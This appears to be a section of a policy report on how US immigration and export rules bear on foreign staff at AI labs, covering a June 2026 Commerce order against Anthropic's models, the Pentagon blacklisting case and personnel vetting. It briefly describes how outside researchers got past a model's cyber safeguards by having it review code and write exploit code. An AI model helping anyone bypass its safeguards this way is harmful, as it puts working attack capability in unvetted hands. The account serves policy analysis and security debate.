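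On May 29 the Department of Homeland Security played the memorandum down, telling the *New York Times* that it was only a reminder that officers have discretion, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS directs green card applicants to undergo adjustment of status period* (2026). By then the Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry had each complained privately to the administration, according to a *Washington Post* report that Samson (2026) summarizes in *Business lobbying, court ruling rattle Trump’s green card crackdown*. The timing suggests that the complaints had some effect, but the department did not withdraw the memorandum.

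Lawyers at the employment firm Littler expect AI companies' staff to do fairly well under the new practice. Zaman, Buchanan and Lopez (2026) predict in *Shifting the Balance* that officers will probably approve applicants who bring an economic benefit or otherwise serve the national interest. A researcher at a leading lab can usually make that case. But under the older practice, a qualified applicant with a clean record could expect approval without arguing that the country needed her. Her prospects now depend more on what an officer thinks of her work and perhaps of her employer.

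A green card applicant who applies from inside the United States can get a work permit while she waits, and after 180 days she can usually move to a similar job at another company without restarting her application. An applicant who has to apply through a consulate abroad has neither advantage. She must rely on her H-1B status until the interview, and the sponsoring employer's job offer must still stand at that point. If the consular officer refuses her, courts will almost never intervene.

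Researchers of some nationalities may be unable to get an immigrant visa through a consulate. Trump has barred most Iranians from entering since June 2025, so an Iranian researcher who left the United States to apply for a visa would probably not get one. USCIS had also stopped deciding many applications from people in the United States who came from Iran or 38 other countries on the president's list. A federal judge struck down those restrictions in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *Court overturns immigration restrictions that left thousands in legal limbo* (2026). The ruling helps people who apply from inside the country but does not lift the entry ban.

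In October, immigrant families, workers and unions asked a judge in Massachusetts to block the green card policy, arguing that it unlawfully breaks with long-standing practice, according to Law360's *Trump's Green Card Policy Shift Must Be Blocked, Groups Say*. The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December.

### The employer's hold and the state's

Companies that sponsor foreign workers also have leverage over them. Economists have studied this leverage for years, mostly by looking at whether sponsored workers change jobs less often or earn less than they otherwise would.

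*How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (Hunt and Xie, 2019) used a large US government survey of college graduates. Workers on temporary visas left their jobs voluntarily about as often as similar Americans. But many of them changed jobs as soon as they got a green card, and the paper estimated from the size of that jump that the wait had reduced their job changes by about 20 percent. The green card application therefore seems to restrict workers more than the visa alone does, because they fear losing their place in the process if they leave.

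The wait also appears to lower their pay. In *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card* (2012), Mukhopadhyay and Oxborrow compared immigrants' earnings before and after they became permanent residents, using a survey of people who got green cards in 2003. They matched workers whose employers had sponsored them with similar immigrants who had come by other routes, and found that a green card raised the sponsored workers' pay by about $11,860 a year.

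A reform in the United Arab Emirates offers a cleaner test, though the migrants there mostly did low-paid work. From 2011 the government let workers change employers at the end of a contract without the old employer's permission. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2016) found that the earnings of workers whose contracts ended after the change rose by about 10 percent. More of them switched employers and fewer left the country. The reform reduced employers' power over workers, but every worker still needed the state's permission to stay.

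There is less evidence on complaints, and it is less direct. Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, studied a US program that brought local police into immigration enforcement at different times in different counties. When a county joined, workers at workplaces with Hispanic staff sent substantially fewer complaints to safety regulators, and injuries there increased. Many of the workers affected had no legal status or had relatives without it, so an engineer with an H-1B visa and several job offers would probably be less afraid. None of these studies measured whether sponsored engineers report misconduct less often than citizens do.

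American law gives whistleblowers on H-1B visas only narrow protection. It bars retaliation against a worker for reporting the employer's violations of visa program rules, such as underpayment, but that provision does not cover an engineer who reports that her lab hid the results of a safety test. If the lab fires her, she has to find a new sponsor within weeks.

An AI researcher in demand can usually leave a vindictive manager, because rival labs will file a new petition for her and pay for the lawyers. Once she has an approved green card petition, she normally keeps her place in the queue when she moves. But changing labs does not help if a government official objects to her file, because USCIS will also decide the new employer's petition and the same consulate will decide whether she can return from a trip abroad.

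### Whether officials meant to gain leverage

The administration's stated aims for these policies are to protect American workers, screen out dangerous people and return green card applications to consulates. Much of what it did fits these aims. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that Trump pointed to a sharp fall in registrations from large outsourcing companies when he renewed the fee. A separate order that day directed officials to look harder at companies that lay off Americans while hiring foreigners. The government has also changed the annual H-1B lottery to favor better-paid workers, which should help frontier labs. It would have had little reason to do this if it mainly wanted leverage over those labs.

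Critics see a broad effort to stop companies from hiring foreigners at all. Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, counts the renewed fee among several new restrictions on employers. Such a policy would be hostile, but it would target foreign workers in general, not their employers' politics.

The company-wide exemption is the best evidence on the other side. If officials only wanted to help hospitals or fill rare specialties, they could have exempted particular occupations, with less need to let the secretary favor one company over its rivals. This administration has also punished employees for their employer's choices, at SentinelOne and the law firms. Still, no public document or testimony shows that an official granted or refused an H-1B exemption for political reasons, or slowed an AI researcher's file to influence her company.

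If officials did begin to use visas in this way, some of the evidence would be public. USCIS publishes the number of H-1B petitions it approves and denies for each employer, so a sudden run of denials at one lab would be visible. The government does not publish consular delays or green card refusals by employer, so a lab could spot a pattern there only by comparing its own cases with those of its rivals.

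## The June 2026 order that shut foreign staff out of Anthropic's models

In a letter on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give any foreign person access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a license. The order covered the engineers on work visas who had helped build the models, though they kept their visas and jobs. Immigration officials decide visas and green cards case by case, whereas this letter restricted a whole group of researchers at once. The Commerce Department allowed them to use Mythos 5 after two weeks and Fable 5 a few days later.

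### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block such work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defending computer systems. Government and private testers had helped the company probe Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

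Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and their findings reached the government. On Friday, June 12, the White House gave Anthropic's executives less than 90 minutes to take the models down, according to NDTV, citing the *New York Times*. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his demand for "an individually-validated license" before Anthropic sent the models to any country or released them to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

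Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after that, and more than 150 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked him to say by June 26 what evidence he had, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

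On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the terms. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

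### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he did not explain why this danger required such a broad ban. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller explanation, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the result amounted to a working cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and they issued the order as a reluctant last resort after it refused. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

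Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor weaknesses that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one weakness, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Neither account mentions that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before the order.

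The Amazon findings do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign spies, who could have used Kimi. But during the negotiations, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. The new filter fits Sacks's claim that there was something to repair. Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

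Anthropic's foreign employees lost access because of how export law defines an export. Neither side's account of the dispute concerned them. Officials feared that outsiders would misuse a public product, and no one is known to have accused any employee of wrongdoing.

### How one letter could do this

The government's legal case had four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control technology that has both civilian and military uses. One section allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.
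2. The department's regulations let the Bureau of Industry and Security inform a company that it needs a license for a particular export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without public notice, and binds only the company that receives it. Lutnick used a version meant for exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.
3. The deemed-export rule extended the requirement to releases inside the United States, so the letter covered a foreign engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Berlin.
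4. Anthropic had to get a license for each such release or withhold the models.

The bureau had often sent such letters to companies that sold chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments help review ordinary license applications, but Lutnick could impose the requirement without their formal approval.

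It is doubtful that the law allowed Lutnick to impose the controls on customers. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sees its answers but never its code or weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as a "release" of the technology is a considerable stretch. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover such access. The rule on military intelligence also names particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to the whole world. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued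 on June 23. The controls ended a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on these questions.

The objections are much weaker for employees who work on the model itself. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy, so giving an engineer access to them is much closer to what export law has long meant by releasing technology. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, and *Harvard Law Review* accepts that access to them is probably a release. A judge could therefore have restored Fable to every customer in Toronto while still barring a Canadian engineer in San Francisco from the files she worked on. A foreign colleague who only typed questions into the finished model would have had the same stronger argument as the customers.

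### Three engineers on one team

Suppose a Canadian engineer on an H-1B visa was working on Fable 5 at Anthropic when the letter arrived. She is a foreign person, so Anthropic would have needed a license before letting her work with the model again.

The second is a Chinese citizen with a green card, so the letter did not apply to him while he worked in the United States. The third came from Iran and later became an American citizen, so the rules do not apply to her either, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*.

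Lutnick had acted because he feared Chinese and Russian intelligence, but on this team his letter excluded only a Canadian, the citizen of a close ally. The rule treats American immigration status as a sign of commitment to the country. Status is simple to check, but it is a crude guide to who might pass secrets to Beijing. If the Canadian's green card had been approved on June 20, she could have gone back to work on Fable the same day, and the immigration officer handling her application would in effect have decided what she could see at work.

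The Canadian would have done better under the ordinary deemed-export rule. A company normally needs a license to show technology to a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the technology to the employee's country, and the United States lets Canada have much technology that it denies to China. Lutnick required a license for every country, so she was in the same position as a Chinese colleague on the same kind of visa.

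Moving abroad would not have helped Anthropic's Canadian engineer. When OpenAI's Kai Chen had to leave the United States in 2025, she could plan to work from Vancouver. The Anthropic engineer would still have been a foreign person there, and sending her the model would also have been an export in the usual sense. Even an American colleague would have needed a license to take the model to London.

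Anthropic said it had cut off all users, not only those the law required it to exclude. It did not say whether citizens and permanent residents on its staff could still work on the models internally.

### "Foreign national" and "foreign person"

Anthropic said publicly that the order covered "any foreign national," including its own employees. In everyday English, that means any citizen of another country, which would include the Chinese engineer with the green card. Lutnick's letter used the legal term "foreign person," which excludes him and would also exclude, for example, a researcher who fled Iran and won asylum last year.

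Anthropic presumably meant the same people as Lutnick did. The bureau's guidance uses "foreign national" loosely before listing the exceptions, and Lutnick used the phrase when he exempted Anthropic's staff in his second letter. But a manager who took Anthropic's wording literally would have locked out every permanent resident on the team, whom the government had no power to exclude under this rule.

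Fear of criminal penalties gives a company reason to exclude too many people, but doing so can also cause legal trouble, because federal law limits discrimination by citizenship status. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over export compliance checks that required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before the company would employ them.

### What the staff lost

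Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for nearly three. They could still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody is known to have lost a job or left the country because of the order.

Foreign staff could not know at the time that the exclusion would be so short, because Lutnick had imposed the requirement "until further notice" and set no conditions for lifting it. Managers gave several different explanations in the first days, according to NDTV. One employee asked, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?"

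Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff from the weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Anthropic finished its new filter while the controls were in force, but it has not disclosed whether the absence of foreign staff slowed the work.

### The rest of the industry

Other labs with foreign staff had reason to worry too. That weekend Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to colleagues that the company had argued forcefully to the government that America's lead in AI depended on hiring the best people from anywhere. He admitted that OpenAI did not yet understand what the order meant for everyone else. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) summarizes his message from a report by the technology news site The Information.

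Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that applying the same rule to every lab might make developing frontier models illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. That goes too far, since companies could apply for licenses, but work could have stopped while they waited. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted many Chinese-born researchers would go home. The controls ended too soon to test his prediction.

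Later in June the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. CNN reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer." OpenAI agreed as a temporary step. Its foreign employees do not appear to have lost access to the model.

Before the order against Anthropic, some administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at all American labs from frontier models, according to reporting by The Information cited in Just Security. Companies objected, and the idea was left out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on June 2. No public draft shows how such a ban would have worked or how seriously officials took it. If the report is right, the industry had persuaded the White House to drop an industry-wide ban just before Lutnick's letter imposed one on Anthropic, ten days after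 the executive order.

Lutnick probably did not intend to revive the idea. He exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the control on Mythos 5 four days before he cleared Fable 5 for public use, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to force them out of the work. But the department can still send similar letters. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate with the government before a release.

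### A license for each engineer

A lab under such an order could try to get its foreign staff back to work by applying for licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) allow only one person per application. The company must send copies of the employee's passport, visa and work permit, and explain exactly what technology she would see and why. Her résumé must cover her degrees, jobs, research and any military service, and explain every gap. The bureau's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong people and if the company accepts its conditions. One condition is a yearly report on whether her job or immigration status has changed.

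The bureau took an average of 62 days to process export license applications of all kinds in 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report*. At that pace, if Anthropic had applied for an engineer the day after Lutnick's letter, the bureau would have decided in mid-August, six weeks after the controls ended. Hundreds of applications from one lab might have taken longer. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes a survey in which 35 percent of companies complained of delays in deemed-export licenses.

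The bureau's standard terms also make a deemed-export license valid only as long as the engineer keeps "a valid visa" and permission to work. A revoked visa alone does not ordinarily stop an engineer from working. But if she needs a deemed-export license, the revocation would apparently end it, and her employer would have to take her off the controlled work. The government could do this without opening a deportation case, and she might be unable to contest it in court.

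### Technology control plans

The bureau also asks applicants for a technology control plan, which sets written rules on who may see controlled technology and how the company keeps it from everyone else. Chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities have used such plans for decades. The bureau looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and regular self-checks. A chip company's plan might include locked rooms, restricted folders and a record of who opened which file.

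AI labs have a harder problem, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. An engineer who tests whether an unreleased model could help someone build a chemical weapon may get an answer that is controlled. *Just Security* therefore recommends that labs record what employees ask their internal models and the models' outputs. It also recommends matching the screening to the job. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who test unreleased models would answer questions about their travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries, and the few who could copy the weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

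Such a plan would not have exempted anyone from Lutnick's letter, but it could have helped Anthropic cut off only the employees it had to and let their colleagues keep working. Labs have good reason to want that, though it would also make a ban on foreign staff easier to impose. In June the government could not bar foreigners from Fable without taking it away from Americans too, and the resulting outcry gave officials a reason to settle quickly. If a lab could lock out its foreign engineers within an hour without affecting anyone else, the government would have less reason to hesitate.

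### Why Chinese nationals are the hardest case

Export rules let companies show some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a license. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, although more of America's foreign-trained AI researchers come from China than from any other country. A lab would need an individual license for each Chinese employee without a green card before giving that employee access to controlled technology.

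The lab could not get a license for some work, because the government's policy under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a separate set of rules covering military technology, is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. A lab cannot always predict which set of rules will apply to a model's answer. If a Chinese engineer asks an unreleased model about missile guidance during a safety test, the reply might contain technical data that she may not lawfully receive. *Just Security* suggests keeping such employees out of tests meant to elicit weapons information, while letting them use the models for other work.

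Changing citizenship helps only partly. The Commerce Department goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, but the arms rules count every citizenship they have ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An engineer who grew up in Shanghai and became Canadian before moving to California is therefore Canadian under the Commerce Department's rules but still Chinese under the arms rules. An American green card would free her from both restrictions.

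The US government has been less strict about chips. When it restricted exports of advanced computing and chipmaking technology to China in October 2022, it still let American companies share much of that technology with Chinese nationals in the United States without a license, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. Officials could make a similar exception for AI models, but in June 2026 they exempted no one until the second letter.

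### Pressure through the employer

Lutnick addressed his order to Anthropic, but it divided the company's staff by nationality and immigration status. Removing the same engineers through immigration law would have required the State Department to revoke their visas and the Department of Homeland Security to bring a case against each of them, and some of the engineers would have won. Under export law, the government did not have to name them, give them reasons or offer them a hearing. Only their employer could apply for the licenses.

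The government won some concessions from Anthropic, which promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, a large amount of computing power for testing and research, and prompt warning of serious flaws in its safeguards. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to some of this anyway. But the government had also interrupted a product with hundreds of millions of users and given allied countries a reason to doubt that they could rely on American AI.

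Nearly all of that cost came from cutting off customers. An order limited to the weights, or to a model the company had not yet released, would affect only staff. It would have a stronger legal basis, because access to weights fits the deemed-export rule far better than a customer's questions do. It might also stay secret, since the government does not publish "is informed" letters. The public learned of the June order within hours because Anthropic had to explain why two of its products had disappeared.

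## The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's foreign staff, and government vetting

Three months before Commerce Secretary Lutnick shut Anthropic's foreign staff out of its newest models, Emil Michael, under secretary of war for research and engineering, told a federal court that those employees were a security risk. He was defending the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company. Responses to such a fear include excluding people by nationality and personnel vetting, which means checking each employee's background, foreign ties and conduct. In June 2026 President Trump told agencies to help willing AI companies with vetting.

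### Why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit every lawful use of it. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop them, and the next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. Michael wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary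 Judgment* (2026).

### The declaration of March 17

Anthropic sued on March 9. In a declaration supporting the government, Michael said that the company employed many foreign nationals to build and support its models, including many from China. He argued that this increased the danger because the employees from China might comply with that country's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese citizens to assist its intelligence services.

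Michael acknowledged that other leading labs had foreign staff. He considered those labs less risky because their leaders had given technical and security assurances and had behaved responsibly. By this reasoning, a Chinese engineer who moved from Anthropic to one of them would pose less risk, even though her citizenship, family and duties under Chinese law would be the same.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case, found very little in the government's record to explain Michael's concerns. She described no comparison of the labs' security, though some labs may well be safer than others with similar staff if they screen people better and watch more closely who copies what. Her detailed account of Michael's original memo does not mention foreign staff, and he seems to have raised the issue only after Hegseth had made his decision.

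Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in his own declaration that company employees had gone through the government's clearance process. As far as he knew, no other American AI company had used cleared staff to build its models for classified systems. The Pentagon's security agency had also given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The facility clearance is good evidence against doubts about the company's leaders, whom the agency has to examine, but weaker evidence about the many researchers who work on the commercial models and have no clearance.

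Anthropic had also taken a harder line on China than the government required. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies, including their overseas operations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

### What the courts relied on

Lin blocked the blacklisting in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The statute at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that Congress had aimed it at covert acts, not at a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and its only remaining complaint specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.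 She did not discuss the company's foreign workforce, although Michael's declarations were in the record.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review such decisions. On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped some government users from doing what they wanted, and to a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation overseas. He ruled that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. His summary of the court's reasons does not mention foreign staff.

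The 2018 law would support Michael's argument better than the law Lin applied. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or extract data from it. A government lawyer could fairly easily argue that this includes a disloyal engineer.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But the rehearing would probably be about what Congress meant by a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing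 En Banc*, criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its answer to that question. The courts may never rule on Michael's claim about Chinese employees, so officials could make it again about another lab.

### What China can demand of its citizens

Michael's fear has a basis in Chinese law. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Officials can detain people who obstruct their work, and prosecutors can charge them in serious cases. The law makes no exception for citizens abroad. It requires agencies to respect individual rights, but an engineer could hardly count on a Chinese court to excuse her from an intelligence officer's request.

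Jeremy Daum, an American scholar who translates Chinese statutes, has argued that the law changes little, because the authorities could put pressure on people without it. If he is right, repealing it would not make a Chinese engineer in San Francisco any safer, and citizenship would be a poor guide to who is exposed. A woman from Chengdu who becomes an American citizen loses her Chinese citizenship and any duty under Article 7, but her parents may still live in Chengdu, where officials can put pressure on them as easily as before.

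Chinese officials have used relatives in this way. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men for their roles in a campaign to pressure Xu Jin, a former Chinese official living in New Jersey, to return to China. The organizers had flown his elderly father from China to persuade him. Two men later left a note at his house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he returned and served ten years in prison. Chinese authorities have also detained relatives of Uyghur journalists at Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

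Those campaigns targeted fugitives and critics, but Chinese intelligence has also looked for engineers to recruit. In 2022 a jury in Chicago convicted Ji Chaoqun, a former graduate student, of acting as a Chinese agent. He had gathered background reports on engineers and scientists his handlers might recruit, including some at defense contractors.

Even a small risk of theft could matter a great deal, because nobody can take back the weights of a frontier model once someone has copied them. Officials can therefore worry about this without believing that most Chinese researchers are disloyal. If the police had visited an engineer's parents, she would also have good reason to hide it from her employer.

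### Linwei Ding

The best-known theft of AI secrets by an employee happened at Google, where Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, became a software engineer in 2019. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers into a notes program on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building in California to make it look as if he were at work.

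In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or bodies under its control. They pointed to his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he wanted to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

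Ding's case supports the view that insider theft is a real danger and that China's government can gain from it. It does not support Michael's particular argument, because prosecutors did not portray Ding as someone intelligence officers had forced to help. He wanted to run a company, and an American engineer with an investor in Shanghai might have had the same motive. Google found the uploads only after it learned that Ding had presented himself at an event in Beijing as the head of a startup. Closer monitoring of bulk copying or of employees' outside jobs might have caught him much earlier.

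### How well nationality predicts theft

Nationality is of some use in predicting who will spy. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 1,485 people whom the authorities had identified as spies in the United States from 1990 to 2019. In a given year, about one in 2.2 million foreign-born people was identified, compared with one in 13.1 million native-born Americans. The foreign-born were therefore about six times as likely to be identified as spies, but the chance for any individual was still tiny.

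Even the sixfold gap is hard to apply to an AI lab, because Nowrasteh counted naturalized citizens among the foreign-born and the victim in most of his cases was the government, not a company. Investigators also find more spies in the groups they watch most closely. Law professor Andrew Kim's study of Economic Espionage Act prosecutions found that about one in five defendants of Asian descent was never proved guilty of spying or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who did enormous damage spying for the Soviet Union and Russia, were both born in the United States and held high clearances.

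An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them Chinese citizens. Each Chinese citizen has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing secrets each year, and everyone else has a one in 10,000 chance, which makes nationality a much stronger predictor than it is in Nowrasteh's data. Over ten years the lab can expect two thefts by Chinese citizens and 0.8 by the others. Excluding all 200 would prevent most of the expected thefts, but the lab would lose about 198 honest researchers and still face a considerable risk from the rest of its staff. If only 30 people need to be able to copy the weights, restricting access to those 30 would reduce the risk from both groups.

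Excluding employees also does nothing about theft by outsiders, who can extract what a model has learned by querying it systematically, without help from an employee. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to extract American AI models.

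### Chinese scientists at the national laboratories

Congress has already argued over the same choice at the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from designing nuclear weapons to running X-ray sources that visiting scientists share. Senators who want tighter rules say the laboratories gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia.

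In December 2024 Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the Energy Department grants a waiver. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025 would extend the ban to all the national laboratories and to Cuban citizens. The bill would let the energy secretary make an exception if the benefits of a person's work outweighed the risks.

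Supporters of a ban often cite a 2022 report by Strider, a private intelligence company. Strider counted at least 162 former Los Alamos scientists who had returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research, some of it on weapons. Most had stolen nothing and took home only what they had learned, as Qian Xuesen did in 1955, and a background check cannot prevent that.

Opponents reply that most foreign visitors do unclassified research that they will publish anyway, and that the department already checks people from countries it considers sensitive. Their case seems the better one for most of the laboratories' open science, but it is weaker for unpublished AI work, where a visitor might see something nobody intends to release. A wider ban could also force frontier labs to leave their Chinese staff out of joint projects with the laboratories.

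### The offer in NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, a week before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. Agencies may share threat intelligence with these companies, stage mock attacks on their systems, help protect their data centers, and assist with "personnel vetting." The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that the partnerships are voluntary.

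A lab has good reason to want this help, because it can confirm an applicant's degrees and call her former managers but cannot search intelligence files to see whether the Shanghai startup on her résumé is a front for the Chinese military. California law also generally requires an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant's background to tell her what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and offer her a copy of the report. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can keep companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shown to the candidate.

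Trump's memorandum does not specify which employees the agencies should check, whether citizens are included, what standard to apply, or who makes the final decision. The agencies had until October 3 to develop the partnerships. By early December, none appears to have announced a vetting program or named a participating lab, though they may have made private arrangements.

### Nationality, ties or access

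Agencies and labs could build such a program around an employee's nationality, her individual ties, or what her job lets her do.

| Basis for vetting | What the vetter looks at | Whom it tends to miss | Whom it tends to exclude wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Passport and immigration status | Citizens who steal for money or under pressure | Foreigners whom no hostile state could easily use |
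| Individual ties | Travel, relatives, outside jobs, debts, foreign contacts | People who lie about their ties or form new ones later | People whose relatives happen to live in the wrong country |
| Level of access | What an employee can copy, change or switch off | People who get around the controls on their job | Few, if most jobs need only light checks |

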